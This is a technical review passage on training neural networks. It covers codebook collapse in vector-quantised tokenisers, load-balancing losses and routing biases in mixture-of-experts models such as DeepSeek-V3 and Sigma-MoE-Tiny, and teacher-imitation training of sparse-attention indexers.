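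Codes can stay unused even when the encoder doesn't move, although Huh and colleagues blame collapse on the moving encoder. In a later experiment, *StableVQ* (2026) froze the encoder and trained only the codebook. With the standard codebook loss, codebook use stalled at about 12.5% after 5,000 steps, even though the codes passed through a shared network that let every update reach all of them. With a modified loss that also gives idle codes the targets of nearby active codes, the codebook reached full use by step 500.

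The reverse experiment froze the codebook and trained the encoder and decoder. The commitment loss spiked, reconstruction oscillated, and the losses eventually stopped being valid numbers. *StableVQ* fixed this by weakening the copied gradient for encoder outputs far from their code. It multiplies each output's gradient by a weight, which is the squared distance from the code to the closest output assigned to it, divided by the squared distance from the code to the output being weighted. The formula doesn't guarantee that this correction switches itself off in healthy training, although the paper describes it that way. If one output lands almost exactly on a code, the weights of all the others assigned to that code fall towards zero, even if they are also close to it.

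### Moving averages and code resets

Many tokenisers drop the codebook loss and set each code to a moving average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. This removes a term from the formula but keeps its objective. A gradient step on half the squared distance, with learning rate $\eta$, gives

$$e_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,e + \eta\, z,$$

which is a moving average. Huh and colleagues point out that this equivalence often goes unnoticed. An unused code still has nothing to average, and *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) finds that both versions collapse unless the codes start out spread like the encoder's outputs.

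Some methods reset unused codes directly. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) moves an unused code to an average of recent encoder outputs, which improved reconstruction in both architectures tested. *NSVQ* (2026) replaces an unused code with a copy of an active one, optionally with a little noise added. It then freezes the encoder once the commitment loss has failed to fall for ten epochs, so that the codes can adjust to fixed encoder outputs.

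Huh and colleagues compared methods starting from random codes. Replacement raised the share of active codes from 6.8% to 99.9% and accuracy from 59.3% to 68.6%. Regrouping the whole codebook every epoch activated 99.0% of codes but gave only 62.7% accuracy. Regrouping also moved codes that were working well, and late in training the learning rate was too low for the network to readjust.

A reset puts codes where the encoder's outputs already are, so it can't recover a direction that the encoder has stopped using. This is why resets alone left Zhao and colleagues' tokeniser with three to five dimensions.

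Sharing weights between codes, for example by applying the same shift and scale to all of them, has become another popular fix. *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (2025) passes all the codes through a learned network. The method used all 16,384 codes and reached an rFID of 1.30 on ImageNet after 40 epochs and 1.17 after 120.

### The rotation trick

Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, changed the copied gradient and left the losses alone. Their method writes the quantised vector as a rotated and rescaled version of the encoder's output:

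$$\tilde e = \text{sg}\!\left(\frac{\lVert e \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert} R\right) z,$$

where $R$ is the rotation that turns $z$ to point along $e$. The decoder still receives exactly $e$. In the backward pass, the gradient goes through the rotation and rescaling, so outputs that share a code can receive different gradients.

On a line with positive codes, the rotation does nothing and only the rescaling affects the gradient. In the two-code example, outputs of 0.8 and 1.4 would get gradients of −2.0 and −1.14 instead of −1.6 each. In more dimensions, when the decoder's gradient points roughly along the code, outputs at a wide angle to the code move further away from it and may reach an unused code. When the gradient points the opposite way, these outputs move closer to the code, which reduces quantisation error.

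Fifty and colleagues changed only the backward pass. They also tested the exact gradient at the encoder's output, which they computed by running the decoder a second time without quantisation. They counted the codes used in each batch, so their usage figures are not comparable with the others in this section.

| Model | Backward pass | Codes used per batch | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE, 8,192 codes | Copied gradient | 100% | 19.0 |
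| | Exact gradient | 84% | 25.4 |
| | Rotation trick | 99% | 16.5 |
| VQGAN, 8,192 codes | Copied gradient | 15% | 0.53 |
| | Rotation trick | 86% | 0.27 |
| VQGAN, 16,384 codes | Copied gradient | 2% | 5.0 |
| | Rotation trick | 27% | 1.1 |

The exact gradient did worse than the crude copy because it is exact for an autoencoder without a quantiser. It trains the encoder for that model, while the decoder learns to work with codes.

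The gain in the first model can't come from using more of the codebook, since training with the copied gradient already used every code. Quantisation error in that model fell to about a seventh, which fits the idea that the trick pulls outputs towards their codes. A weakness of the trick, which the plain copy doesn't share, is that it depends on where zero lies. When vectors are very short, the angle between output and code can exceed 90 degrees, which turns the gradient the wrong way. The codebook and commitment losses remain, although a moving average replaces the codebook loss in the VQ-VAE experiments.

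### Finite scalar quantisation

*Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) removes the learned codebook. The encoder outputs only a few numbers, usually fewer than ten. The quantiser maps each one into a fixed range with a smooth S-shaped function, then rounds it to one of a few levels. Each combination of levels serves as a code, so four numbers with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 1,000 codes.

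The codes are fixed, so they need no codebook loss, and the encoder's outputs are bounded, so they need no commitment loss to limit their growth. The rounding step still uses a straight-through estimator. No loss term directly encourages even use of the codes, but the reconstruction loss does so indirectly, because an encoder that spreads its outputs over more combinations gives the decoder more information.

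On small ImageNet images, the fixed grid used almost all of its 16,384 codes. A learned codebook never used more than about 1,024, even with an extra loss that encourages wider use. The learned codebook reconstructed images slightly better when codebooks were small, which makes sense because its codes can move to fit the data. Its reconstructions were best at 2,048 codes and got worse with larger codebooks, while the grid's kept improving.

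In full-sized systems, the learned codebook and the grid performed almost equally. For image generation, the learned codebook had an FID (the same measure as rFID, applied to generated images) of 4.51, and the grid had 4.53. In depth estimation, their errors were 0.468 and 0.473, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The learned codebook had a clearer advantage in colouring black-and-white photographs, scoring 16.90 against the grid's 17.55.

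The learned codebook relied on regular resets for its depth result. Without them, it used only 0.78% of its 4,096 codes, or about 32, and predicted depth maps with jagged edges. However, the error rose only to 0.490, so the other 99% of the codes had reduced it by less than 5%.

### Entropy losses and larger tokenisers

Another way to prevent collapse is to reward even use. Xiong, Liew and colleagues (2025), in *GigaTok*, add the loss

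$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[H(e \mid z)\big] - H(e),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the codes. The first term rewards a clear choice of code for each output. The second rewards equal use of all the codes across the data.

Using all codes equally often is not optimal for reconstruction. If 90% of image patches show plain sky and the codebook has 1,000 codes, equal use would give 900 of them to sky. The loss also takes a lot of memory for large codebooks, since its memory use grows in proportion to the number of codes, as *WeTok* (2025) notes.

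At a large enough scale, the entropy loss can still determine whether training works. Xiong and colleagues trained a tokeniser with 622 million parameters, but when they used the same recipe at 2.9 billion, codebook use stayed low and the reconstruction loss did not converge. Adding the entropy loss fixed both problems. In *MergeTok* (2026), which already trains with several other auxiliary losses, the same kind of term made reconstruction slightly worse, and the final design leaves it out. The term seems worth including when a codebook would otherwise collapse. *Selftok* (2025) combines it with a commitment loss and a moving-average codebook of 32,768 codes, but reports that some codes still ended up far from the encoder's outputs early in training and were rarely used.

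Even the reconstruction loss is a proxy when the tokeniser is meant for generating images. Xiong and colleagues trained three ordinary tokenisers of increasing size, then trained the same small generator on the tokens from each. The larger tokenisers reconstructed images better but made the generated images worse, because their tokens were harder to predict. When they added another auxiliary loss, which pulls the decoder's internal features towards those of DINOv2, a pretrained image model, both reconstruction and generation improved as the tokeniser grew.

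Bigger codebooks can also improve reconstruction without improving generation. With finite scalar quantisation, Mentzer and colleagues found that reconstruction kept improving as they added codes, but generated images stopped improving at about 4,096 codes. The limit depends partly on the size of the generator. In *Spherical Leech Quantization for Visual Tokenization and Generation* (2025), going from 16,384 to 196,560 codes improved the generated images when the generator was large.

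## Load-balancing losses in mixture-of-experts routers

Mixture-of-experts models can collapse much as codebooks do, with the router sending most tokens to a few experts and leaving the rest unused. Designers usually prevent this by adding an auxiliary loss that penalises uneven use of the experts. But this loss can reach its intended minimum while the load is still uneven. It also discourages experts from specialising if designers compute it on too little text at a time.

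### Routing a token

An ordinary language model passes every token through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has $N$ such networks, called experts, and runs only $k$ of them for each token. The router, usually a single weight matrix, gives each expert $i$ a score $h_i$ based on the token's vector $x$. A softmax turns the scores into gate probabilities $q_i$, and top-k keeps the $k$ highest. The layer's output is

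$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(x),$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its gate weight. Some models use the gate probability itself as the weight, while others rescale the chosen probabilities so that they add up to 1.

A mixture-of-experts model can hold far more weights than it uses on any one token. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion weights that uses 37 billion of them per token. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers picks eight of 256 experts for each token and also runs one shared expert on every token.

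### What the main loss teaches the router

Top-k blocks the gradient for the choice itself, but some gradient reaches the router through the gate weights. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the main loss with respect to $y$. The derivative with respect to $g_i$ is then $\delta \cdot E_i(x)$, which measures whether more of expert $i$'s output would lower the loss. With two active experts and rescaled weights, the router's first score gets the gradient

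$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_1} = g_1 g_2\; \delta \cdot \big(E_1(x) - E_2(x)\big).$$

The router therefore learns which of its two chosen experts is more useful. The unchosen experts' scores get no gradient, and the layer never computes those experts' outputs. Without rescaling, these scores do get a gradient, but only because raising them shrinks the chosen experts' weights, so this gradient still contains no information about the unchosen experts' outputs.

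If a model activates only one expert and rescales the active experts' weights to sum to 1, that expert's weight is always 1, so the main loss gives the router no gradient. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore omits the normalisation in this case.

Activating a single expert per token seems to be a weak choice in general. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 language models with up to 6.6 billion weights to compare mixture-of-experts designs. One full-sized expert per token gave worse predictions than two half-sized ones, even though the full-sized experts doubled the number of expert weights. Li and colleagues suggest that a router may need several active experts to calibrate their scores against each other.

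### Two reasons to balance the load

*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) explains that routing collapse reinforces itself. An expert with a small early lead gets more tokens, so it trains faster. The router then sends it even more tokens, and the other experts fall further behind.

*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for balancing the load across experts. The first is that experts that rarely get tokens learn little, which wastes the model's capacity. The second is that imbalance slows the model down, because large models spread their experts over many processors and a layer finishes only when the busiest processor does. If four experts each run on their own processor and one gets 70% of the tokens, its processor has 2.8 times an even share of the work, and that step takes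 about 2.8 times as long as it would with an even split.

Good learning doesn't require equal loads. An expert that specializes in a rare language might be most useful with few tokens, as long as it gets enough to train well. Equal loads matter mainly for the hardware, where the load at each moment counts rather than the average over a month of training.

Some systems limit how many tokens an expert can accept. Tokens over the limit skip the expert, which can make predictions worse. Dropless routing processes every token, no matter how uneven the load is, and Li and colleagues found that it gave a small but fairly consistent improvement.

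### The load-balancing loss

The standard auxiliary loss is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, p_i,$$

where $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the routed tokens and $p_i$ is its mean gate probability over the batch. Both sets of numbers add up to 1. The weight on this loss is often between 0.001 and 0.01.

As in H-Net's ratio loss, training treats the count $f_i$ as a constant, and the gradient flows only through $p_i$. In a batch of $T$ tokens, expert $i$'s score on one token gets the gradient

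$$\frac{N}{T}\, q_i \Big(f_i - \sum_j q_j f_j\Big).$$

For each token, gradient descent lowers an expert's score if the expert's load is above average and raises it if the load is below. The average is taken over all experts, weighted by the token's gate probabilities.

The loss is 1 when loads are perfectly even. Other combinations also give 1, and some give less, although designers usually treat 1 as the minimum. The table shows examples with four experts and one active expert per token.

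| Routing | Token shares $f$ | Mean gate probabilities $p$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| Uneven, confident choices | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.08 |
| Uneven, uniform mean probabilities | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| Uneven, busiest expert wins narrowly | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.226, 0.258, 0.258, 0.258 | 0.94 |

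In the last row, the busiest expert receives 70% of the tokens, with a gate probability of 0.28 on each, against 0.24 for each of the others. The other three experts each receive 10% of the tokens, with a probability of 0.7 against 0.1 for each of the others. The busiest expert's mean probability is $0.7 \times 0.28 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.226$, the lowest of the four, although it handles most of the tokens.

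Su and Liu (2026), in *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE*, prove an identity that can be rearranged as

$$L_{\text{balance}} = 1 + N \sum_i \Big(f_i - \frac1N\Big)\Big(p_i - \frac1N\Big).$$

The loss thus measures whether busy experts also have high mean probabilities. It equals 1 whenever the loads $f$ or the mean probabilities $p$ are uniform, and drops below 1 when busy experts have below-average probabilities. Su and Liu also show that when $f$ and $p$ are close, the loss is close to $N\sum_i p_i^2$, which does have its only minimum at perfect balance. The loss therefore works as designers expect when the router gives nearly all its probability to the experts it selects, because $p$ is then close to $f$.

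The unintended objective is to make the busiest experts win by small margins. H-Net's ratio loss can fall below 1 for the same reason.

### The shortcut in Sigma-MoE-Tiny

The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (Microsoft Research, 2025) describes this shortcut in a model that has 20 billion weights but uses only 0.5 billion per token. Each of the model's 56 layers has up to 96 experts and activates one per token.

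In early experiments, the balancing loss came close to its ideal minimum in both the lower and the higher layers. In layer 52, the experts' token shares became roughly even while the gate probabilities stayed uneven. In layer 0, the token shares stayed uneven even though the gate probabilities became nearly uniform. The busiest expert got close to three times its even share, and the least busy got almost no tokens.

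Even when $p$ is uniform, the loss's gradient lowers the busiest expert's scores if the shares are uneven, as in the table. But it can't separate tokens whose vectors the router can't distinguish. If every token had the same vector, all of them would go to one expert, and lowering that expert's score would eventually send them all to another, so the loads would be uneven at every step.

This may explain why the problem appears in the lowest layers, where a token's vector depends mostly on which token it is. With one active expert out of 96, a common token that makes up 3% of the text can by itself give an expert 2.9 times its even share. With eight active experts, an even share is 8.3% of tokens, so the same token makes up only about a third of that. The Microsoft team attributes the shortcut more generally to the difficulty of routing tokens in lower layers when so few experts are active.

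To fix this, the team activated more experts in the first eight layers: 8, 8, 6, 6, 4, 4, 2 and 2. After 90% of training, it switched each of these layers to one active expert. The loads in layer 0 were much more even throughout training, including after the switch.

To measure how switching affects accuracy, the team continued training from one checkpoint with and without the switch. After another 200 billion tokens, the model that switched scored 63.53% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 63.69% for the one that didn't. The switch reduced computation by cutting the active weights from 0.65 billion to 0.5 billion, and lowered accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points. This comparison doesn't measure how much the schedule improves accuracy over training with one active expert from the start.

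The team also tried to remove the shortcut by changing the loss. It replaced the token counts with a relaxation $\hat f_i$, the mean gate probability from a softmax with an adjustable temperature, and divided by the average of each token's highest probability:

$$\frac{N \sum_i \hat f_i^{\,2}}{\text{average highest probability}}.$$

With four experts, uniform probabilities give a loss of 4, while confident, balanced choices give 1. This loss made the expert loads in layer 0 much more even, but the model did worse on MMLU.

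### Balancing small batches spreads every subject over every expert

The standard loss also depends on which tokens it is computed over. In large training runs, each group of processors handles a micro-batch of a few text sequences. Common training software computes the balancing loss for each micro-batch and averages the results. Qiu and colleagues point out that a micro-batch often contains text from only one subject area, so the loss pushes the router to spread that subject's tokens evenly over all the experts.

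Suppose two of four experts specialise in computer code and the other two in novels. In a micro-batch of code, the token shares are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and with confident choices the loss is 2. A micro-batch of novels also gives 2. If half the whole batch is code and half is novels, the loads across it are even and the loss is 1. The loss therefore penalises this specialisation only when it is computed separately on each micro-batch.

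The fix adds little communication because processors share only their token counts, one number per expert. When the full batch is too large to process at once, a buffer adds up the counts from successive micro-batches. The table shows the effect of counting more sequences together. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model (active weights) | Training tokens | Sequences counted together | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
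|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B (0.6B) | 120B | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| | | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5 | 15.3 |
| 3.4B (0.6B) | 400B | 4 | 7.347 | 49.0 | 21.3 |
| | | 512 | 7.198 | 49.8 | 25.4 |
| 15B (2.5B) | 400B | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0 | 48.1 |
| | | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8 | 54.3 |
| 43B (6.6B) | 120B | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0 | 42.1 |
| | | 128, with buffer | 5.779 | 57.3 | 46.3 |

Perplexity is a steadier measure here than GSM8K. The small model trained on 400 billion tokens scored 28.8 on GSM8K when load was balanced over 128 sequences, higher than with 512, although perplexity was slightly worse with 128. On the same model, balancing over 8 sequences instead of 2 improved perplexity more than activating six experts instead of four, which takes 50% more expert computation.

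The experts also became more specialised with whole-batch balancing. With micro-batch balancing, most experts had similar selection frequencies on English literature, and none exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. With whole-batch balancing, many exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, few of which were among the most used for code. These frequencies show which text each expert receives, but not what it has learned to do with that text.

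Weakening the micro-batch loss did not have the same effect as balancing over the whole batch. Cutting its weight from 0.008 to 0.004 and then 0.001 changed perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154 and then 8.159, all well above the 8.038 that whole-batch balancing reached with a weight of 0.008.

The order of training also mattered. In another set of 100,000-step runs, balancing over two sequences at a time gave a perplexity of 7.383, and balancing over 512 gave 7.199. Switching from 2 to 512 after 10,000 steps closed just over half the gap, giving 7.283. Qiu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to routers settling on their choices early, so balancing over two sequences can have a lasting effect even after the switch.

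The wider scope doesn't fix the shortcut, however. Microsoft already used whole-batch balancing when it found the problem in Sigma-MoE-Tiny.

### The shuffled-batch control

Counting over a larger batch includes more varied tokens, and also more of them, which makes the measured loads less noisy. To separate these effects, Qiu and colleagues collected the routing choices from the whole batch, drew a random sample with as many tokens as a micro-batch, and computed the token shares from this sample.

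| Tokens that set the shares | Perplexity, 120B training tokens | Perplexity, 400B training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-batch | 8.167 | 7.383 |
| Random sample of the same size | 8.041 | 7.214 |
| Whole batch | 8.038 | 7.198 |

The random sample achieved 98% of the improvement in the shorter runs and 91% in the longer ones, so variety accounts for nearly all of the benefit. The sample mixes subjects as well as sequences within each subject, so we can't tell from this control how much each kind of mixing contributes.

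The number of tokens matters little, as a rough calculation shows. A micro-batch of four sequences contains 16,384 tokens. If a model picks four of 64 experts for each token and the tokens are independent, chance alone changes an expert's load by only about 3%. Drawing all the text from one subject can change the load far more.

### Balancing against a running average

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical account of the same problem. Balancing each batch and then averaging the penalties is not the same as balancing the average load. For the squared penalty $N\sum_i p_i^2$, the difference is easy to write down:

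$$\mathbb{E}\Big[N \sum_i p_i^2\Big] = N \sum_i \bar p_i^{\,2} + N \sum_i \text{Var}(p_i),$$

where $\bar p_i$ is expert $i$'s mean gate probability over all the training text. The last term penalises any variation between batches, including the variation that comes from experts specialising in different subjects.

Their method keeps a running average $m_i$ of each expert's mean gate probability and applies a stop-gradient to it. In the version they recommend, the auxiliary loss is $N\sum_i p_i(\log m_i + 1)$, which penalizes probability more heavily on experts whose running average is high. They compared batches of 32 and 512 on a model with 986 million active weights. With the standard loss, the model scored 41.96 on MMLU at the smaller batch size and 42.74 at the larger. With their method, it scored 42.88 and 43.18. Their method's smaller gap between batch sizes fits their explanation,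 although batch size also affects training in other ways.

The method has its own weakness, because it tracks gate probabilities and not token counts. If every $m_i$ is equal, the loss gives no gradient, however uneven the token shares are, whereas the standard loss would still give one. Chen and colleagues' overall measure of balance also uses gate probabilities, so it can't reveal this imbalance. However, they also plotted the loads of the busiest and least busy experts, which stayed closer to even than with the standard loss. A version that kept a running average of the token counts gave validation losses within 0.01 of the original at all four model sizes, so designers may be able to avoid the weakness with little effect on validation loss.

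### What wider balancing costs in speed

Whole-batch balancing can leave the load uneven at any given moment. If one group of processors is working on code, its code experts will be busy and its other experts idle. Qiu and colleagues found that whole-batch balancing increased the time per training step of their 43-billion-weight model from 1.55 to 1.64 seconds, or 5.8%. About one percentage point of this came from sharing the counts, and most of the rest from uneven loads.

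Adding a micro-batch loss with 1% of the weight of the main balancing loss improved hardware efficiency, reducing the time per step to 1.59 seconds, and raised perplexity only slightly, from 5.779 to 5.795.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also describes using large micro-batches to even out the load across experts during training, and extra copies of experts to even it out once the model is in use.

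### DeepSeek's routing biases

DeepSeek-V3 balances the load across its experts mainly without an auxiliary loss. Each expert has a bias $b_i$, and the router picks the experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is the expert's score after a sigmoid. The gate weights come from $s_i$ alone. After each training step, the system counts the tokens each expert received across the whole batch, then lowers $b_i$ by $\gamma$ for overloaded experts and raises it by $\gamma$ for underloaded ones. DeepSeek set $\gamma$ to 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion training tokens and to zero for the last 500 billion.

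Suppose a token has scores of 0.60 for expert A and 0.55 for expert B, and the biases start equal. If A stays overloaded and B underloaded, the gap between their biased scores shrinks by 0.002 per step, and the token moves to B after 26 steps. The gate weight for B is still computed from its original score of 0.55.

The biases add no gradient, so they don't push the router's weights away from what the main loss favours. They still affect what the model learns, because they change which tokens each expert trains on. Han and Zhong show that the update rule, which lowers the biases of busy experts, approximately solves the assignment problem of maximising the total score of the chosen experts while giving every expert the same number of tokens. The method therefore still aims for equal load, whether or not that helps the model predict text.

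Han and Zhong also prove that, if the scores never change and the steps are small enough, every expert's load eventually stays within $N - 1$ tokens of the target. With the 64 experts and about 262,000 tokens per batch in their experiments, every load would stay within 63 tokens of a target of 24,576. But for a batch of that size, the proof requires a step below about 0.000004, whereas the step used in practice is 0.001. The proof explains why the method tends towards balance but doesn't guarantee this result in a real training run.

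### Evidence for and against the biases

The next table compares the biases with auxiliary losses. Lower numbers are better in every row except MMLU.

| Experiment | Measure | Biases | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 15.7B weights | Bits per byte | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| Same report, 228.7B weights | Bits per byte | 0.652 | 0.656 |
| Same report, 1B weights | Validation loss | 2.253 | 2.258 per sequence, 2.253 per batch |
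| Same report, 3B weights | Validation loss | 2.080 | 2.085 per sequence, 2.080 per batch |
| Qiu and colleagues, 4 sequences | Perplexity | 8.521 | 8.167 |
| Qiu and colleagues, 512 sequences | Perplexity | 8.080 | 8.038 |
| Han and Zhong, 1B weights | Validation loss | 3.654 | 3.690 |
| Chen and colleagues, batch of 512 | MMLU | 42.46 | 42.74 |
| *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report*, layer 0 | Busiest expert's load, relative to an even share | about 40 times | about 3 times |

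In DeepSeek's two larger comparisons, the biases did better overall than the auxiliary loss. On the 228.7-billion-weight model, they raised the GSM8K score from 70.7 to 74.5 and the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 40.2 to 46.3, although MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.2. But the biases balanced load across the whole batch, while DeepSeek's usual auxiliary loss balanced it within each sequence. An auxiliary loss computed over the whole batch matched the biases exactly in the 1B and 3B models, so the advantage seems to come from balancing over the whole batch rather than from avoiding the auxiliary loss's gradient.

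The results from Qiu and colleagues agree with this. Widening the scope improved both methods. The biases did much worse than the loss when both used only four sequences, and slightly worse when both used 512. The two methods used different functions to compute gate scores, so this small difference may not come from the balancing.

Han and Zhong's result is more favourable to the biases. The auxiliary loss gave the most even loads, with an imbalance of 0.074 against 0.089 for the biases, but the worst predictions. Each run made more than 200 passes through WikiText-103, a dataset of about 100 million words. The ranking might differ in ordinary language-model training, which rarely repeats text so often.

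DeepSeek-V3 also kept a small auxiliary loss for each sequence, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. The method's usual name, "auxiliary-loss-free" balancing, therefore doesn't quite describe the finished model. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeek as finding that the biases do worse without an auxiliary loss, but in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*'s ablation, most scores improved even with all auxiliary losses removed.

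### Too many experts for one step size

The clearest evidence against the biases comes from models with many experts or very few active ones. In layer 0 of Sigma-MoE-Tiny, adding the biases left the least busy expert with no tokens after 2,000 steps, while the busiest received almost half of all tokens. The Microsoft team explains that the loads never evened out, so the biases kept growing until they outweighed the router's scores.

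Raising every bias by the same amount doesn't change which expert the router selects, so growth alone can't be the whole explanation. The gaps between the biases must have become large compared with the gaps between the scores. This could happen easily in layer 0, where the gate probabilities were nearly uniform at about 0.01 each. If the run used DeepSeek's step of 0.001, a few updates could have moved most of the tokens to different experts at once.

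In their configuration study, Li and colleagues tested balancing-loss weights of 0.0001 and 0.01, each with and without biases. No combination was clearly best with up to 128 experts, but with more experts the biases made predictions worse. They suggest that a bias update step of 0.001 is too coarse. With 512 experts, the average gate probability from a softmax is only 0.002, and one update can change the gap between an overloaded and an underloaded expert by the same amount. DeepSeek-V3 is less exposed to this problem because its sigmoid scores don't have to add up to 1, so they don't have to shrink as the number of experts grows.

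The study is inconsistent about which combination was worst. It is the lower loss weight without biases in the text, but the higher weight with biases in a figure caption. More broadly, the study found that balancing settings within a reasonable range matter much less than the number and size of the experts. Every run had some balancing loss, so the study doesn't show what happens without one.

### Routing in DeepSeek-V4

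DeepSeek still uses the biases in its newer models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), both models in the series, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, combine the biases with a slight balancing loss on each sequence. The models score experts with the square root of a softplus (a smooth version of the rectifier) instead of a sigmoid. Like the sigmoid, this function scores each expert separately, so the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total.

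The first few layers have experts but no learned router. A fixed hash function assigns each token to experts by its vocabulary ID, so the same token always goes to the same experts. DeepSeek-V3 had instead used ordinary feed-forward networks in its first three layers, which need no routing.

Hash routing leaves no hard decision to train in those layers, so it needs neither a gradient nor a balancing loss. But it can't adapt the choice of experts to a token's context, and it doesn't guarantee even loads, since some tokens are much more common than others. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the change without giving a reason, but the lowest layers are also where Microsoft's learned routers failed to balance.

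## Selectors trained to imitate a teacher

An expert router gets some gradient from the main loss because its scores weight the outputs of the experts it picks. In the usual form of sparse attention, the selector's scores only determine which tokens the model attends to, so the main loss gives them no gradient. Designers instead train the selector to imitate a teacher, usually the model's own attention. This works well in practice, but it rewards the selector for agreeing with the teacher even when the teacher's choices don't lead to good predictions.

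### Choosing which tokens to read

In an ordinary attention layer, each token gathers information from all the tokens before it. An attention head turns the current token into a query vector, and each earlier token into a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query with every key, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights $p_s$ that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values:

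$$o = \sum_s p_s v_s.$$

Each layer runs many heads in parallel. Every query meets every earlier key, so the work grows with the square of the text's length.

Sparse attention limits the average to $k$ tokens. A small network called an indexer gives every earlier token a cheap score, top-k keeps the highest-scoring tokens, and the heads compute their weights over those tokens alone. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a language model that reads 2,048 tokens for each query. It trained on sequences of 128K (131,072) tokens, so late in a sequence each query reads about 1.6% of the text. The indexer's score for an earlier token $s$, given the query at position $t$, is

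$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\, \max(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s,\, 0),$$

where $j$ runs over the indexer's own heads, and $q$, $k$ and $w$ are small vectors and weights that it computes from the layer's input. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but it has few heads and uses 8-bit numbers, so it needs much less computation than full attention.

### DeepSeek's two training stages

DeepSeek added the indexers to a finished model with ordinary attention, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus.

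The first stage is a warm-up in which the model keeps its dense attention and every weight outside the indexers stays frozen. For each query, the training code adds up the attention weights of all the heads and rescales them to sum to 1. This gives a target distribution $p_t$ over the earlier tokens. A softmax turns the indexer's scores into a second distribution, $\hat p_t$, and the loss is the KL divergence between the two:

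$$\sum_s p_{t,s} \log \frac{p_{t,s}}{\hat p_{t,s}}.$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score $I_{t,s}$ is $\hat p_{t,s} - p_{t,s}$. Training therefore raises the score of any token that gets a smaller share from the indexer than from the attention heads. This gradient is exact and needs no pseudo-derivative. The warm-up took 1,000 steps of 16 sequences each, or 2.1 billion tokens.

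The second stage switches on the top-k selection and trains all the weights. The language-modelling loss trains the main model, while the KL loss continues to train the indexers but now compares the two distributions only over the selected tokens. A stop-gradient on each indexer's input prevents the KL loss from changing the main model, much as the frozen decoder does in gated sparse autoencoders. This stage took 15,000 steps of 480 sequences each, for a total of 943.7 billion tokens.

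The sparse model performed about as well as its predecessor on short and long texts. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, it scored four points higher. The comparison shows that the recipe works, but the extra training could also have affected the scores.

### Selecting blocks instead of tokens

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to blocks of 128 neighbouring tokens, which suit graphics processors better than scattered single tokens. A block's score is the highest score of any token in it. Each query reads 16 blocks, again 2,048 tokens, and these always include the block that contains the query. DeepSeek's heads all share one selection, but MiniMax divides the heads into four groups that select separately. Each group has its own teacher, the average attention of its heads.

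Models with 109 billion weights were trained on 3 trillion tokens. One model began using sparse attention after a warm-up of 40 billion tokens. Another used dense attention for 2.6 trillion tokens before switching to sparse attention. RULER tests how well a model retrieves information from long texts.

| Benchmark | Dense attention | Sparse from the start | Converted to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
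| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32K tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| LongVideoBench | 38.5 | 41.8 | 38.9 |

The model that was sparse from the start matched or beat the dense one on most tests, although its attention needs 28.4 times less computation at a length of a million tokens. The converted model did somewhat worse in mathematics and coding. A smaller experiment confirmed that the learned selection is useful, since a model with the same budget that always read the first block and the most recent tokens had higher perplexity on agent tasks throughout training.

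### Keeping the imitation loss out of the main model

Lai and colleagues tested parts of the recipe on a pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters. When they removed the stop-gradient on the indexer's input, the KL loss also began to train the main model. With a large weight on that loss, spikes in its gradient made the language-modelling loss diverge within a few hundred steps. With a smaller weight, training stayed stable, but scores on ordinary short-text benchmarks gradually fell. Restoring the stop-gradient fixed both problems.

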